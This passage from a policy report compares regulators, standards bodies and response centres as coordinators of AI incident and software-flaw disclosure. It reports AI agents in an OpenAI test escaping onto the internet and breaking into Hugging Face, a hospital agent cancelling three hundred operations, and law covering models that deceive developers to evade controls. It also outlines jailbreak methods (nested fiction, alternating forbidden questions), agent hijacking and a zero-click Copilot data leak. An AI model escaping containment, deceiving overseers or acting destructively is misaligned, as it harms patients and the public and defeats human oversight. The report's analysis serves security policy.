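Europe has put some of that influence into law through DORA, which lets EU financial authorities directly oversee technology suppliers they consider critical to finance and fine those that refuse to provide information. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AI developers could be added if enough banks come to depend on their models. The two volunteers have no contract with a bank and no product to sell, so regulators could not pressure them this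 way, and they would need an engineer's help instead.

### New York puts a financial regulator in charge of AI

New York has gone further with its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which gives the state's Department of Financial Services authority over large AI developers whether or not they serve banks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Under the final version, developers send their reports to a new office in the department instead of to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

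The law applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets these reporting duties:

- A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so.
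- If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These are due every three months unless the two agree on another schedule.

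The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model, tampering with a model or loss of control over one, if this leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

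An incident in July 2026 shows how much this could leave out. According to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased model, when the agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so under the new law OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if it met the test for deception. It might have appeared later in the quarterly summaries.

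The hospital whose scheduling agent cancelled three hundred operations would have trouble too. The reporting duty falls on the model's developer, and the agent was doing something the hospital had allowed. The hospital could use the office's form for reports from the public, but the law does not require the office to review those reports or to warn other hospitals. The law does not cover ordinary software flaws.

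New York's RAISE Act protects reports from freedom of information requests, but the office that receives them may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported on November 18 that Attorney General Letitia James had formed a unit to enforce the law. As with other compulsory reporting, developers will probably send only what the law requires.

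The office is still small. It made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman previously led compliance at an AI security company. Fees from large developers will fund the office, which should protect it from budget cuts like those that damaged CISA. The Trump administration may still try to stop it. A December 2025 presidential order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has criticised New York's approach as part of a "patchwork of conflicting state laws".

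## The case for a standards body

New York's law, CISA's playbook and the EU's AI Act each define an AI incident differently. Some organisation has to write common definitions so that companies can report in terms everyone understands. In the United States, the obvious choice is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST can't fine companies and doesn't gather intelligence, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests AI models with their developers' agreement. The main argument against NIST is that it fell badly behind on a public vulnerability database in 2024 and has not caught up.

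Many companies follow NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework, although the law doesn't require most of them to. In March 2025, NIST also revised its common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. Two developers could use it to work out whether they had seen the same attack.

NIST has failed at least once to keep its distance from the intelligence agencies, though. In 2006 it approved an NSA-promoted method of generating random numbers for encryption. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a weakness in the method, and NIST told people to stop using it. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA on some standards. A German maker of scan viewers would probably trust NIST more than the NSA, but not completely.

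### What CAISI learns from developers

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and the centre had by then renegotiated the earlier agreements. The agreements let CAISI test the companies' models before and after release and do research with the companies. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

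Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets its staff measure how much harm a model could do if an attacker got past the safeguards. The staff have to test the product as sold to learn how easily an attacker could do that.

OpenAI described the best public example in September 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser on a person's behalf, and later tested the released product. It found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. That was fast, but only one company had to act,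 and it controlled the product, whereas the image library case involved two volunteers and forty makers.

A developer that gives CAISI a model may also be letting other agencies examine it. NIST says evaluators from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose founding members in 2024 included the NSA.

The June 2026 executive order gives NIST only a consulting role in the classified test that the NSA's director uses to identify "covered frontier models", as Rosen and O'Brien explained in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*. Horizon reported that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to evaluate models and pushed for CAISI to have a more central role. A more central role makes sense because CAISI already had the agreements and the experience, and a civilian agency can more easily discuss its findings with engineers who have no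 security clearance.

OpenAI also has an interest in who tests its models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that much of the government's testing depends on cooperation from the companies that build the models. A company may prefer an evaluator that needs its permission. Relying on consent is less of a problem for a coordinator, since CERT/CC has always worked that way, but CAISI could not make an unwilling developer fix anything.

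### The centre's position in late 2026

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after a few days in the job. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

By October the government had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The following month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre had been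 asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, or about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics fear that officials could alter or soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. None of this proves that anyone has interfered with a test, but in 2026 the centre lost much of the openness and distance from politics that are the best reasons to choose a standards body.

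### Writing the rules and running the operation

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish two standards that already cover much of coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a maker deals with outsiders, including how it should receive reports and publish warnings. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the maker's internal work, from confirming a flaw to releasing a fix. Katie Moussouris, who criticised the decision to have the Treasury lead Gold Eagle, helped write both. A 2022 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5895, adds advice for cases that involve many makers.

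All forty makers in the image-library case could have learned what to do from these documents. But nobody at either organisation would have tracked down the former contributor who got the message through to the volunteers.

In a 2020 law on the security of internet-connected devices, Congress told NIST to write disclosure guidelines for federal systems, following the two ISO/IEC standards as far as practicable, and told the Department of Homeland Security to administer them. This division let each agency do what it was good at, but it also meant that NIST would not be the first to see where its guidelines failed.

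The most useful common definitions for AI incidents come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The criteria cover, for example, what happened, who was harmed, how severe the harm was and what the AI system was doing. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of people's legal rights or damage to property. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't is a "hazard".

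The hospital agent that cancelled three hundred operations fits the OECD's definition, which doesn't require an attacker like CISA's playbook or fifty deaths like one part of New York's law. But the framework is voluntary, and the OECD has no response team. Its incident monitor relies mainly on news reports, so other hospitals would probably hear of the problem from the press first.

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

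NIST's National Vulnerability Database supplements CVE records with details that security teams need, such as a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. Contractors do this work, which NIST calls enrichment, and they generally kept up with new records until 2024.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the database's trouble to a contract that only a small business could hold. In January 2021, a larger company bought NIST's contractor. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement, but they had none when the contract lapsed in February 2024, and processing almost stopped. A new contract began in May, but the new team did not finish training until November. CISA had also stopped funding the database, after paying nearly $3.8 million in fiscal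 year 2023, about half of that year's total.

NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. Instead, the backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. The inspectors found that the database had no strategic plan.

Two federal agencies, CISA and NIST, also duplicated each other's work. CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024 and invited NIST to issue a joint statement, but NIST did not take part. NIST would not use CISA's data until March 2025, because NIST's own system could not show which agency an entry came from. The inspectors counted at least 21,000 cases of duplicated work, some of it by the same contractor. This is a bad sign for Gold Eagle, which depends on cooperation among more than two agencies.

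NIST accepted all six of the inspectors' recommendations but suggested their evaluation was incomplete. Its defenders blame budget cuts and the effect of AI on vulnerability research, according to CSO's *US government report slams NIST for NVD backlog* (2026). The workload did grow. NIST (2026) said that submissions rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and that it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. But a surge in reports doesn't explain why NIST failed to replace its contractor in the 19 months it had to do so.

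Since April 15, 2026, NIST has given priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to use, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order treats as critical. It aims to enrich those in CISA's catalogue within one business day, IT Pro reported. Other new flaws still appear in the database, but as "lowest priority". NIST moved the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled", and users can email to request a particular record. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference on April 15, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

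The policy is a sensible form of triage, but it would work poorly for the image library. Unless attackers were already using the flaw, NIST might give it priority only if somebody knew that federal agencies ran a product containing the library, and nine of the forty makers had kept no record of using the library.

To test how consistent severity scores are, the inspectors also had two specialists separately assess each of 69 flaws using the industry's standard scoring system. The specialists gave identical answers for only eight. Different answers can still produce similar scores, and NIST says its own analysts have months of training and double-check their work. Even so, people using the same standard can evidently reach different judgements. In the library case, the choice between "high" and "moderate" made a difference of 15 days.

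### How the CVE programme nearly lost its contract

The CVE programme, which began in 1999, gives security flaws the identification numbers that NIST's database relies on. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the programme under a contract with CISA, and more than 530 organisations can assign the numbers.

On April 15, 2025, MITRE confirmed that federal funding for the CVE programme would lapse the next day. It warned the programme's board of damage to vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reported. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Matt Hartman, then a senior CISA official, later said there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". That may well be true, but it would mean a paperwork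 delay could have stopped a service that much of the world uses.

Alternatives appeared within weeks. Several members of the CVE board announced a non-profit foundation that they hoped would take over the programme. Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre launched a system that lets organisations number flaws without a central authority. ENISA opened a European vulnerability database, which EU law had already required.

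None of them has replaced CVE. The European database uses CVE numbers, an ENISA official said in Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). ENISA has instead taken on more work inside the CVE programme, where it now oversees some of the European organisations that assign numbers and wants the same standing as CISA and MITRE.

The immediate danger has passed. CISA's extension lasted 11 months, and in January 2026 the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March" (CSO, 2026). According to sources quoted in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026), CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and the programme appeared to have become a protected line in CISA's budget.

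### The attempt to secure it in law

Two Democratic members of the House, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, tried to give the programme a firmer basis through an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who used to work at CISA, explained its terms for the security company runZero (2026). The amendment would have put the programme under CISA by law, made any money from Congress available for more than one year, and authorised voluntary foreign contributions. A new board of up to 15 people would have replaced the existing one. CISA's director would have appointed the rotating members but could have removed them only for specific causes.

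Beardsley liked much of this, including a board with real authority, but he feared that overt American control could lead other countries to set up their own numbering systems. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office at CISA helps oversee CVE, welcomed legal recognition but warned against rules that would make the programme hard to change. The House Rules Committee did not select the amendment for debate, so the full House never voted on it.

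In September CISA published its own plan to improve the programme's governance and records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress.

CISA's money played a part in both the troubles at NIST's database and the CVE scare. A second funder can leave, as CISA did, so a coordinator needs a reserve as well as more funders. It also needs each new contract to start before the old one ends. NIST's database nearly stopped when its contract lapsed with no replacement ready, and NIST's leaders then took more than a month to provide extra money for a new contract. Being outside the government doesn't remove the problem, because CERT/CC also relies heavily on federal money.

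### Do CVE numbers suit AI-system flaws?

CVE numbers suit AI-found software flaws because these are ordinary flaws in ordinary products. The difficulty is volume, as the CVE programme had published more than 67,000 records by mid-September 2026 and was forecast to reach 96,000 for the year (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). A new pilot will let selected AI companies assign numbers to flaws they find with their own models. Under this arrangement, the AI developer in the library case could have assigned a number on January 11, before the coordinator did so on February 22, and the duplicate might have been easier to manage.

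Some flaws in AI systems also fit the CVE system. In June 2025 Microsoft gave a CVE number to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending a specially written email, even if nobody clicked on it. The case involved a named product, a maker that could fix it and an obvious breach of security.

A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon is a worse fit. It defeats the developer's safeguards, but nobody has broken into a computer or stolen any data. The same prompt may work on several companies' models. Some of these models change without a new version number, and people alter the copies they download. A numbering scheme for such flaws would need agreed names for all these models and versions. NIST could reasonably write those names, but keeping the list up to date would be a large job, and naming the affected products is already the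 slowest part of its work on ordinary software.

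## The case for an independent response centre

CERT/CC has tracked down affected products and their makers for 38 years, longer than any other candidate. Its staff work for a university, so they don't answer to intelligence agencies, prosecutors or bank examiners. But the federal government pays for most of their work, and outsiders have twice had good reason to ask whose interests the centre was serving.

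### What independence offers

A coordinator outside the government can take reports from anyone. A finder can report to CERT/CC without a security clearance, an American passport or even an account, and the centre is more likely to take on a case if the finder wants to stay anonymous. In the image-library case, the student whose AI agent crashed one of the forty products might hesitate to tell a government agency about testing somebody else's software, because an agency is more intimidating than a university centre like CERT/CC.

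CERT/CC can't fine or inspect vendors and has no product to protect, so it can ask rivals to work on the same problem. Its notice *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)*, published on November 16, 2026, describes a recent example. Apple's file system can treat two spellings of a file name, such as one with "ß" and one with "ss", as the same name. Several vendors' archive and packaging tools treated them as different, so an attacker already on the computer could get past a safety check and overwrite protected files. Each vendor had to fix its own code, and several had issued patches by the time the notice came out.

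A foreign maker also has less to fear from a university than from the NSA, though how much less depends on what the university passes on to its sponsors.

### The worm that nobody was in charge of

On November 2, 1988, a worm, or self-copying program, written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, began spreading across the early internet. It reached about 6,000 computers when only about 60,000 people were online, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). No organisation had the job of responding. People phoned the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, where two researchers, Bill Scherlis and Stephen Squires, spent 72 hours answering questions and connecting the teams at Berkeley and MIT that were analysing the worm.

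The fixes existed before most people could get them. Within hours, a friend of Morris's posted instructions for stopping the worm, but the message took more than a day to get through. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so they could not receive advice by email.

Scherlis wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On November 14 DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, and the two agreed to put the team in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced it on December 6, and the first emergency call came that night, from a federal laboratory with an intruder in its computers. The work took ten days. Victims look for discretion, and more than 26 years later the team's director, Richard Pethia, still would not give a reporter the details.

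The choice of a university owed a lot to that chance meeting. Other hosts were available, and DARPA's press release (1988) gave the NSA's National Computer Security Center and NIST a leading role in setting up similar teams for other groups of computer users. By 2015 there were 316 response teams in 69 countries. Many belong to governments, so their number is evidence that response teams are useful but not that they need to be independent.

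### Why researchers lost patience

CERT/CC won makers' cooperation in its first decade largely by being patient. It checked a report, told the maker privately and published a warning once there was a fix, so a maker that cooperated risked very little.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, wrote in the newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001) that CERT/CC became a clearinghouse for flaws at a time when secrecy was normal. Because the centre waited for a fix before publishing, makers had little reason to hurry, and the researchers who found the flaws complained that they went unrepaired for months or years. From 1993, many researchers instead published flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code and without warning the maker. This practice became known as full disclosure.

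CERT/CC changed its policy on October 9, 2000, to publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had a patch. Shawn Hernan, who led its work on flaws, announced the change on Bugtraq. The policy allowed earlier or later publication in special circumstances, such as when attackers were already using a flaw or when the repair required a change to a technical standard. The centre still refused to publish attack code, as ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) reported. Its earlier advisories had covered only the flaws it considered particularly serious, so the new policy also widened what it published, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes*.

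CNET called CERT/CC's 45-day deadline an "ultimatum" in its headline. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thought it was far too generous because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". But he also told Government Technology that the centre was "damned if they do, and damned if they don't". Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq, attributed the change to younger programmers at CERT/CC who had grown up with full disclosure.

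The deadline gave a centre without legal powers some leverage, because a maker that ignored a report now knew roughly when its customers would hear about it. The deadline is still 45 days, though under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* the centre will negotiate another date where necessary. In return, the centre's notice includes, word for word, any statement the maker sends.

The 45-day limit seemed harsh in 2000 but is now fairly relaxed. From January, Anthropic will allow only 30 days for severe flaws. In the library case, 45 days from when the coordinator first saw the report would have ended on March 12, more than two weeks after everyone published, so the finder's deadline would have determined the timing.

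### From relayed emails to a shared room

Until 2020, CERT/CC coordinated mostly by encrypted email, with its staff relaying messages between finders and makers. If one of the thirty-one makers in the library case wanted to know whether an older version of the library had the flaw, CERT/CC would forward the question to the finder, wait for an answer and then send it to every maker that might need it. Sharing one answer could take more than thirty emails, each a chance to use the wrong encryption key or leave somebody out.

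VINCE replaced this with a shared discussion page for each case, where the finder and all the invited makers can read and answer each other's posts. In Art Manion's announcement, CERT/CC said it was "intentionally stepping back from the role of central communications hub". It expected to spend less effort on each case and handle more of them. CERT/CC added in its FAQ that the new arrangement "fosters goodwill and trust among those involved".

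VINCE, CERT/CC's shared platform for coordinating vulnerability reports, probably helps when the participants already want to cooperate. But a maker that joins late can read everything posted before it arrived, so one careless or dishonest participant can leak the whole discussion. A maker that is behind schedule may not want to admit it in front of competitors. It can message CERT/CC privately, but users can't send private messages to each other. Makers without an account can't see the case at all, and checking that a new user works for a particular company may delay their access. The two volunteers in the library case would also have to learn to use VINCE as the deadline approached.

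CERT/CC promises users a reply within three days, but it doesn't take every case. It considers whether a maker has been silent for about two weeks, whether several makers are affected, and whether the flaw could do damage across a country or the world. The image library meets at least the first two conditions. An ordinary flaw with a responsive maintainer meets none of them, so CERT/CC can leave it to the finder and the maintainer. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, especially if, as Moussouris warns, the centre can't afford enough analysts.

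### Early warnings for paying members

In April 2001 CERT/CC and a trade association, the Electronic Industries Alliance, formed the Internet Security Alliance. Companies would pay $2,500 to $70,000 a year, depending on revenue, and would generally receive warnings 45 days before the public. CERT/CC had previously shared such early warnings only with federal agencies, according to HITBSecNews' *CERT group to sell cyber-threat warnings* (2001). A news report reproduced in *Cashing in on Vaporware* named the agencies as the Defense Department and the General Services Administration.

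NGSS, a small British security firm, cut ties with CERT/CC in about early 2003 over the sharing of the firm's findings with paying sponsors. Mark Litchfield, one of its founders, had learned from a software maker that government departments already knew about flaws that had no patch. He told Internet News, in *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*, that CERT/CC had given sponsors six of the firm's findings. "We don't profit from our own vulnerability discoveries," he said, "so why should they?" In March 2003 the Danish firm Secunia started a competing mailing list, partly to protest special treatment for paying customers.

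CERT/CC did not deny giving early warnings. Its manager, Jeff Carpenter, said the disclosure policy had been public for more than two years. He said it allowed the centre to tell anyone who could help with a solution and with whom it had "a trusted relationship". The policy listed sponsors and alliance members among them. Carpenter said the centre was "not out to make money" and used sponsorship to support its mission. Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions* had reported in 2001 that CERT/CC would not collect the members' fees directly.

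The sources give no example of a member misusing a warning, and there is a good argument for telling the operators of important systems early, since members such as Boeing and FedEx could have used the time to protect themselves. But charging for early warnings created a financial incentive to keep flaws private, because membership was worth more the longer they stayed private. CERT/CC had introduced the 45-day deadline to answer complaints about secrecy, and within months that period had become the head start that companies paid for. According to Litchfield, CERT/CC also refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement because its sponsors would not allow it. Carpenter declined to discuss the details of those talks, so this remains one side's account. If it is accurate, the sponsors had a say in who saw a finder's report.

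### The Tor research

Tor is a network of volunteer-run computers that hides who is communicating with whom. In the first half of 2014, somebody ran many malicious computers on it to identify the people who ran and visited "hidden services", websites that can be reached only through Tor. Two researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, Alexander Volynkin and Michael McCord, had planned a conference talk on unmasking Tor users but withdrew it on July 21. On July 30 the Tor Project, the non-profit behind the software, announced that it had stopped the attack, which it linked to the two researchers, and patched the flaw.

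In November 2015 the Tor Project's director, Roger Dingledine, accused the university of taking $1 million from the FBI to carry out the attack. *How Tor's privacy was (momentarily) broken, and the questions it raises* (2015), a post on the security researchers' blog Bentham's Gaze, reports that the FBI denied paying. The university said in a statement that it sometimes received subpoenas for its research, complied with lawful ones and received "no funding for its compliance". The Register (2015) noted that the statement did not quite confirm a subpoena in the Tor case.

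A court order confirmed it the following February in the case of Brian Farrell, who was accused of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, an online drug market. According to Motherboard, the order established that the institute had observed Farrell's internet address during research on Tor "funded by the Department of Defense", and that investigators had subpoenaed the information. The attack allegedly supplied evidence in a child pornography case too.

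The record supports the university's account of the subpoena, and no public evidence supports the claim of a $1 million payment. But the university did not say who had wanted the research or whether an ethics board had approved an experiment that could expose innocent users. Chris Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union told Threatpost, in *Carnegie Mellon Says It Was Subpoenaed-And Not Paid-For Research On Breaking Tor*, that a subpoena alone would not have prevented the university from answering these questions.

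The researchers, who listed affiliations with CERT, never privately reported their findings to the Tor Project, and for a coordinator that is the worst part. Dingledine said they shared some information only when asked. CERT/CC's main request to other researchers is to tell the maker what they find. As far as is publicly known, the Tor work was not part of the centre's disclosure service, but a researcher in another country who found a flaw could hardly be expected to know which part of the institute did what.

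Subpoenas also limit how well an independent centre can protect the people who report to it. CERT/CC can't prosecute the student in the library case, but a prosecutor could demand its files on how the student tested the product. A private non-profit in the United States would have the same problem. It could reduce the risk by accepting anonymous reports and deleting personal details when a case closes, since a subpoena can only obtain what the centre has kept.

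### What the centre has learned about AI

In August 2023 the Software Engineering Institute started an AI Security Incident Response Team, and the team was fully operational by October. It deals with flaws in AI systems that matter to defence and national security organisations. It responds to incidents, develops tools for finding flaws, maintains a framework for managing them and watches for new threats.

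Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented the team's early lessons at a security conference in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They concluded that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", that they can occur anywhere in a system, and that existing security processes can handle them with some changes. One example was a memory leak in code that runs on graphics processors, which could expose sensitive data without any fault in the model itself. But they said that the complexity of AI systems made triage harder and that the tools for identifying flaws were inadequate. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

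A cybersecurity team would naturally conclude that AI vulnerabilities and incidents belong to cybersecurity. That view fits leaked memory well, but CERT/CC's published notices about chatbots less well.

The simplest case was "Time Bandit" in January 2025. Questions about a particular historical period could confuse ChatGPT into giving dangerous advice. One company, OpenAI, controlled the product, and it sent CERT/CC a statement.

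In April 2025 the centre published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which described two ways of getting past chatbots' safeguards. In the first, the user asked a chatbot to imagine one fictional scenario inside another. In the second, the user asked it how it should not reply to a request, then switched between ordinary and forbidden questions. Almost the same wording worked on products from eight companies for the first method and seven for the second. A finder who told only one developer would have left the others exposed, so this kind of case needs a coordinator.

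CERT/CC contacted most of the companies on March 6. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, replied three weeks later, which is modest evidence that a foreign company will deal with a centre whose notices carry the words "Sponsored by CISA". But DeepSeek disputed the finding, saying that the model had made up the "internal parameters" in the example, not leaked them. It considered this "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability". The notice lists no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X.

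DeepSeek had a point, since nobody had broken into its computers, and CERT/CC itself rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own. But the notice is confusing because its main text includes DeepSeek among the companies affected by both techniques, while its list of makers marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by one and "Unknown" for the other. CERT/CC records a maker's position without ruling on it, which helps keep makers talking. With ordinary software, a reader can often test who is right, but a hospital choosing a chatbot would find that much harder.

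The centre had even less success in November 2025 with companies that sell AI voice agents for phone calls. A researcher found that criminals could easily use Retell AI's agents for large-scale fraud. CERT/CC notified Retell on August 29 and four competitors in late September, but none had replied by publication on November 24. Kriplani (2025), in *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency*, could only advise the public to be careful about what they told an AI voice agent, and developers to limit what their agents could do. Publication gave users no patch to install, because the companies controlled the service and had not agreed that anything was wrong with it.

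Such disagreements are common. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that companies differ widely on whether and how they acknowledge flaws specific to AI. No coordinator can settle these disagreements alone, but a widely accepted definition of such flaws from a standards body would strengthen its position.

Several researchers want an independent body to do this work. *Mind the Gap* (2024) proposes a third party to monitor reports of AI security incidents and advise those affected. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a "Disclosure Coordination Center" to send each report to all the companies it concerns. McIlvenny co-wrote the longer paper behind this proposal, so the support for the institute's approach does not come entirely from outside. In July 2026 the university said that CERT/CC and the AI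 team would also review AI flaws sent to VINCE through FLARE-AI, the common reporting form.

None of this would help the hospital whose scheduling agent cancelled three hundred operations much. CERT/CC's criteria for taking a case are about flaws in products, and the AI team mainly serves defence and national security organisations. The institute has people who could investigate what went wrong, but they would need funding to work for hospitals.

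### Who pays for independence

The centre receives money from one government department through another department's contract with a university. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), a technical report on coordinating disclosure among many parties, includes a notice stating that the Department of Homeland Security funded the work under the contract for operating the institute, which the Defense Department sponsors.

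There is no public evidence that CISA or the Pentagon has told CERT/CC to delay disclosing a particular flaw. But a funder can influence a centre less visibly, such as by choosing which work to pay for. That may be why the institute has an AI incident team for defence organisations but not for hospitals. A funder can also run short of money or let a contract lapse, as nearly happened with the CVE programme.

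An endowment would best protect the centre from hostile budget cuts, but it would have to be large. A fund that spends 4 per cent of its value each year would need $250 million to support a centre costing $10 million a year, about the budget of the government's AI testing centre. The fund would also pay out roughly the same amount however many reports arrived, which is awkward when AI models are finding flaws by the thousand. If AI developers supplied the money, they would need to give it outright, because a developer that could ask for it back would have more influence over the centre than CISA does now.

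Membership fees could grow with the workload, but members may expect early warnings in return, as the Internet Security Alliance shows. A centre could instead charge for training or better software and give early warnings only to people who can help repair or contain the flaw, whether or not they pay. That would make membership less attractive, and some companies would probably stop paying.

Several governments could share the cost, so that no single one could close the centre by cutting its budget. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet and sends free warnings to network owners and national response teams, had to raise money quickly from other companies and donors in 2020 when Cisco, its main funder, withdrew. It has since received British government funding. But each government that pays for a coordinator may ask for the early warnings that the Defense Department used to get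 from CERT/CC. The funding agreement would have to rule out such early access, and the centre would have to publish who received each warning and when, so that finders could check.

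## The case for an industry-run sharing centre

Companies pay for an industry-run centre and write its rules, so it can often do without the kind of federal contracts that CERT/CC depends on. The usual form is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which collects warnings from companies in one industry and passes them to the other companies in it. An ISAC is probably the best body to circulate quick warnings among companies that run similar systems. It is much less effective when the people who can fix a flaw are not members, as the two volunteers in the image-library case would not be.

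### What companies tell each other

A bank under attack wants to know whether other banks are seeing the same thing, and the others want to hear about it because they may be next. Staff at different banks run similar systems and use the same jargon, so a short message is often enough. In testimony to Congress, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (2015), which represents the industry on security policy, compared this kind of sharing to a neighbourhood watch.

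Rivalry between banks hinders sharing less than one might expect. Jason Witty, then U.S. Bank's security chief, said in American Banker's *A Glimmer of Hope for Cyberthreat Data Sharing* that banks had realised long ago that "we don't compete on safety and soundness". A theft from one bank can make customers nervous about all of them. Unlike a regulator, other banks also can't fine a bank that reports an incident.

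### A warning centre inside the FBI

ISACs come from the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), which President Clinton signed on May 22. The directive also allowed the FBI to build up its National Infrastructure Protection Center, which was to warn companies about attacks and investigate the attackers. In some circumstances the president could assign the centre to support the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

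The directive also told officials to encourage companies to create a sharing centre of their own. Industry would decide how it worked, but the White House suggested that it have "non-regulatory and non-law enforcement missions" and pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model. The directive described a single centre, but industries set up separate ones, starting with finance in October 1999.

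GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2001), the congressional auditor's report on the FBI centre, found that the finance and telecommunications ISACs received the FBI's warnings but sent no information back. The finance ISAC's rules barred every US government body from access to its resources. In May 2000, the finance ISAC knew about the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the FBI centre did, but did not warn the FBI centre.

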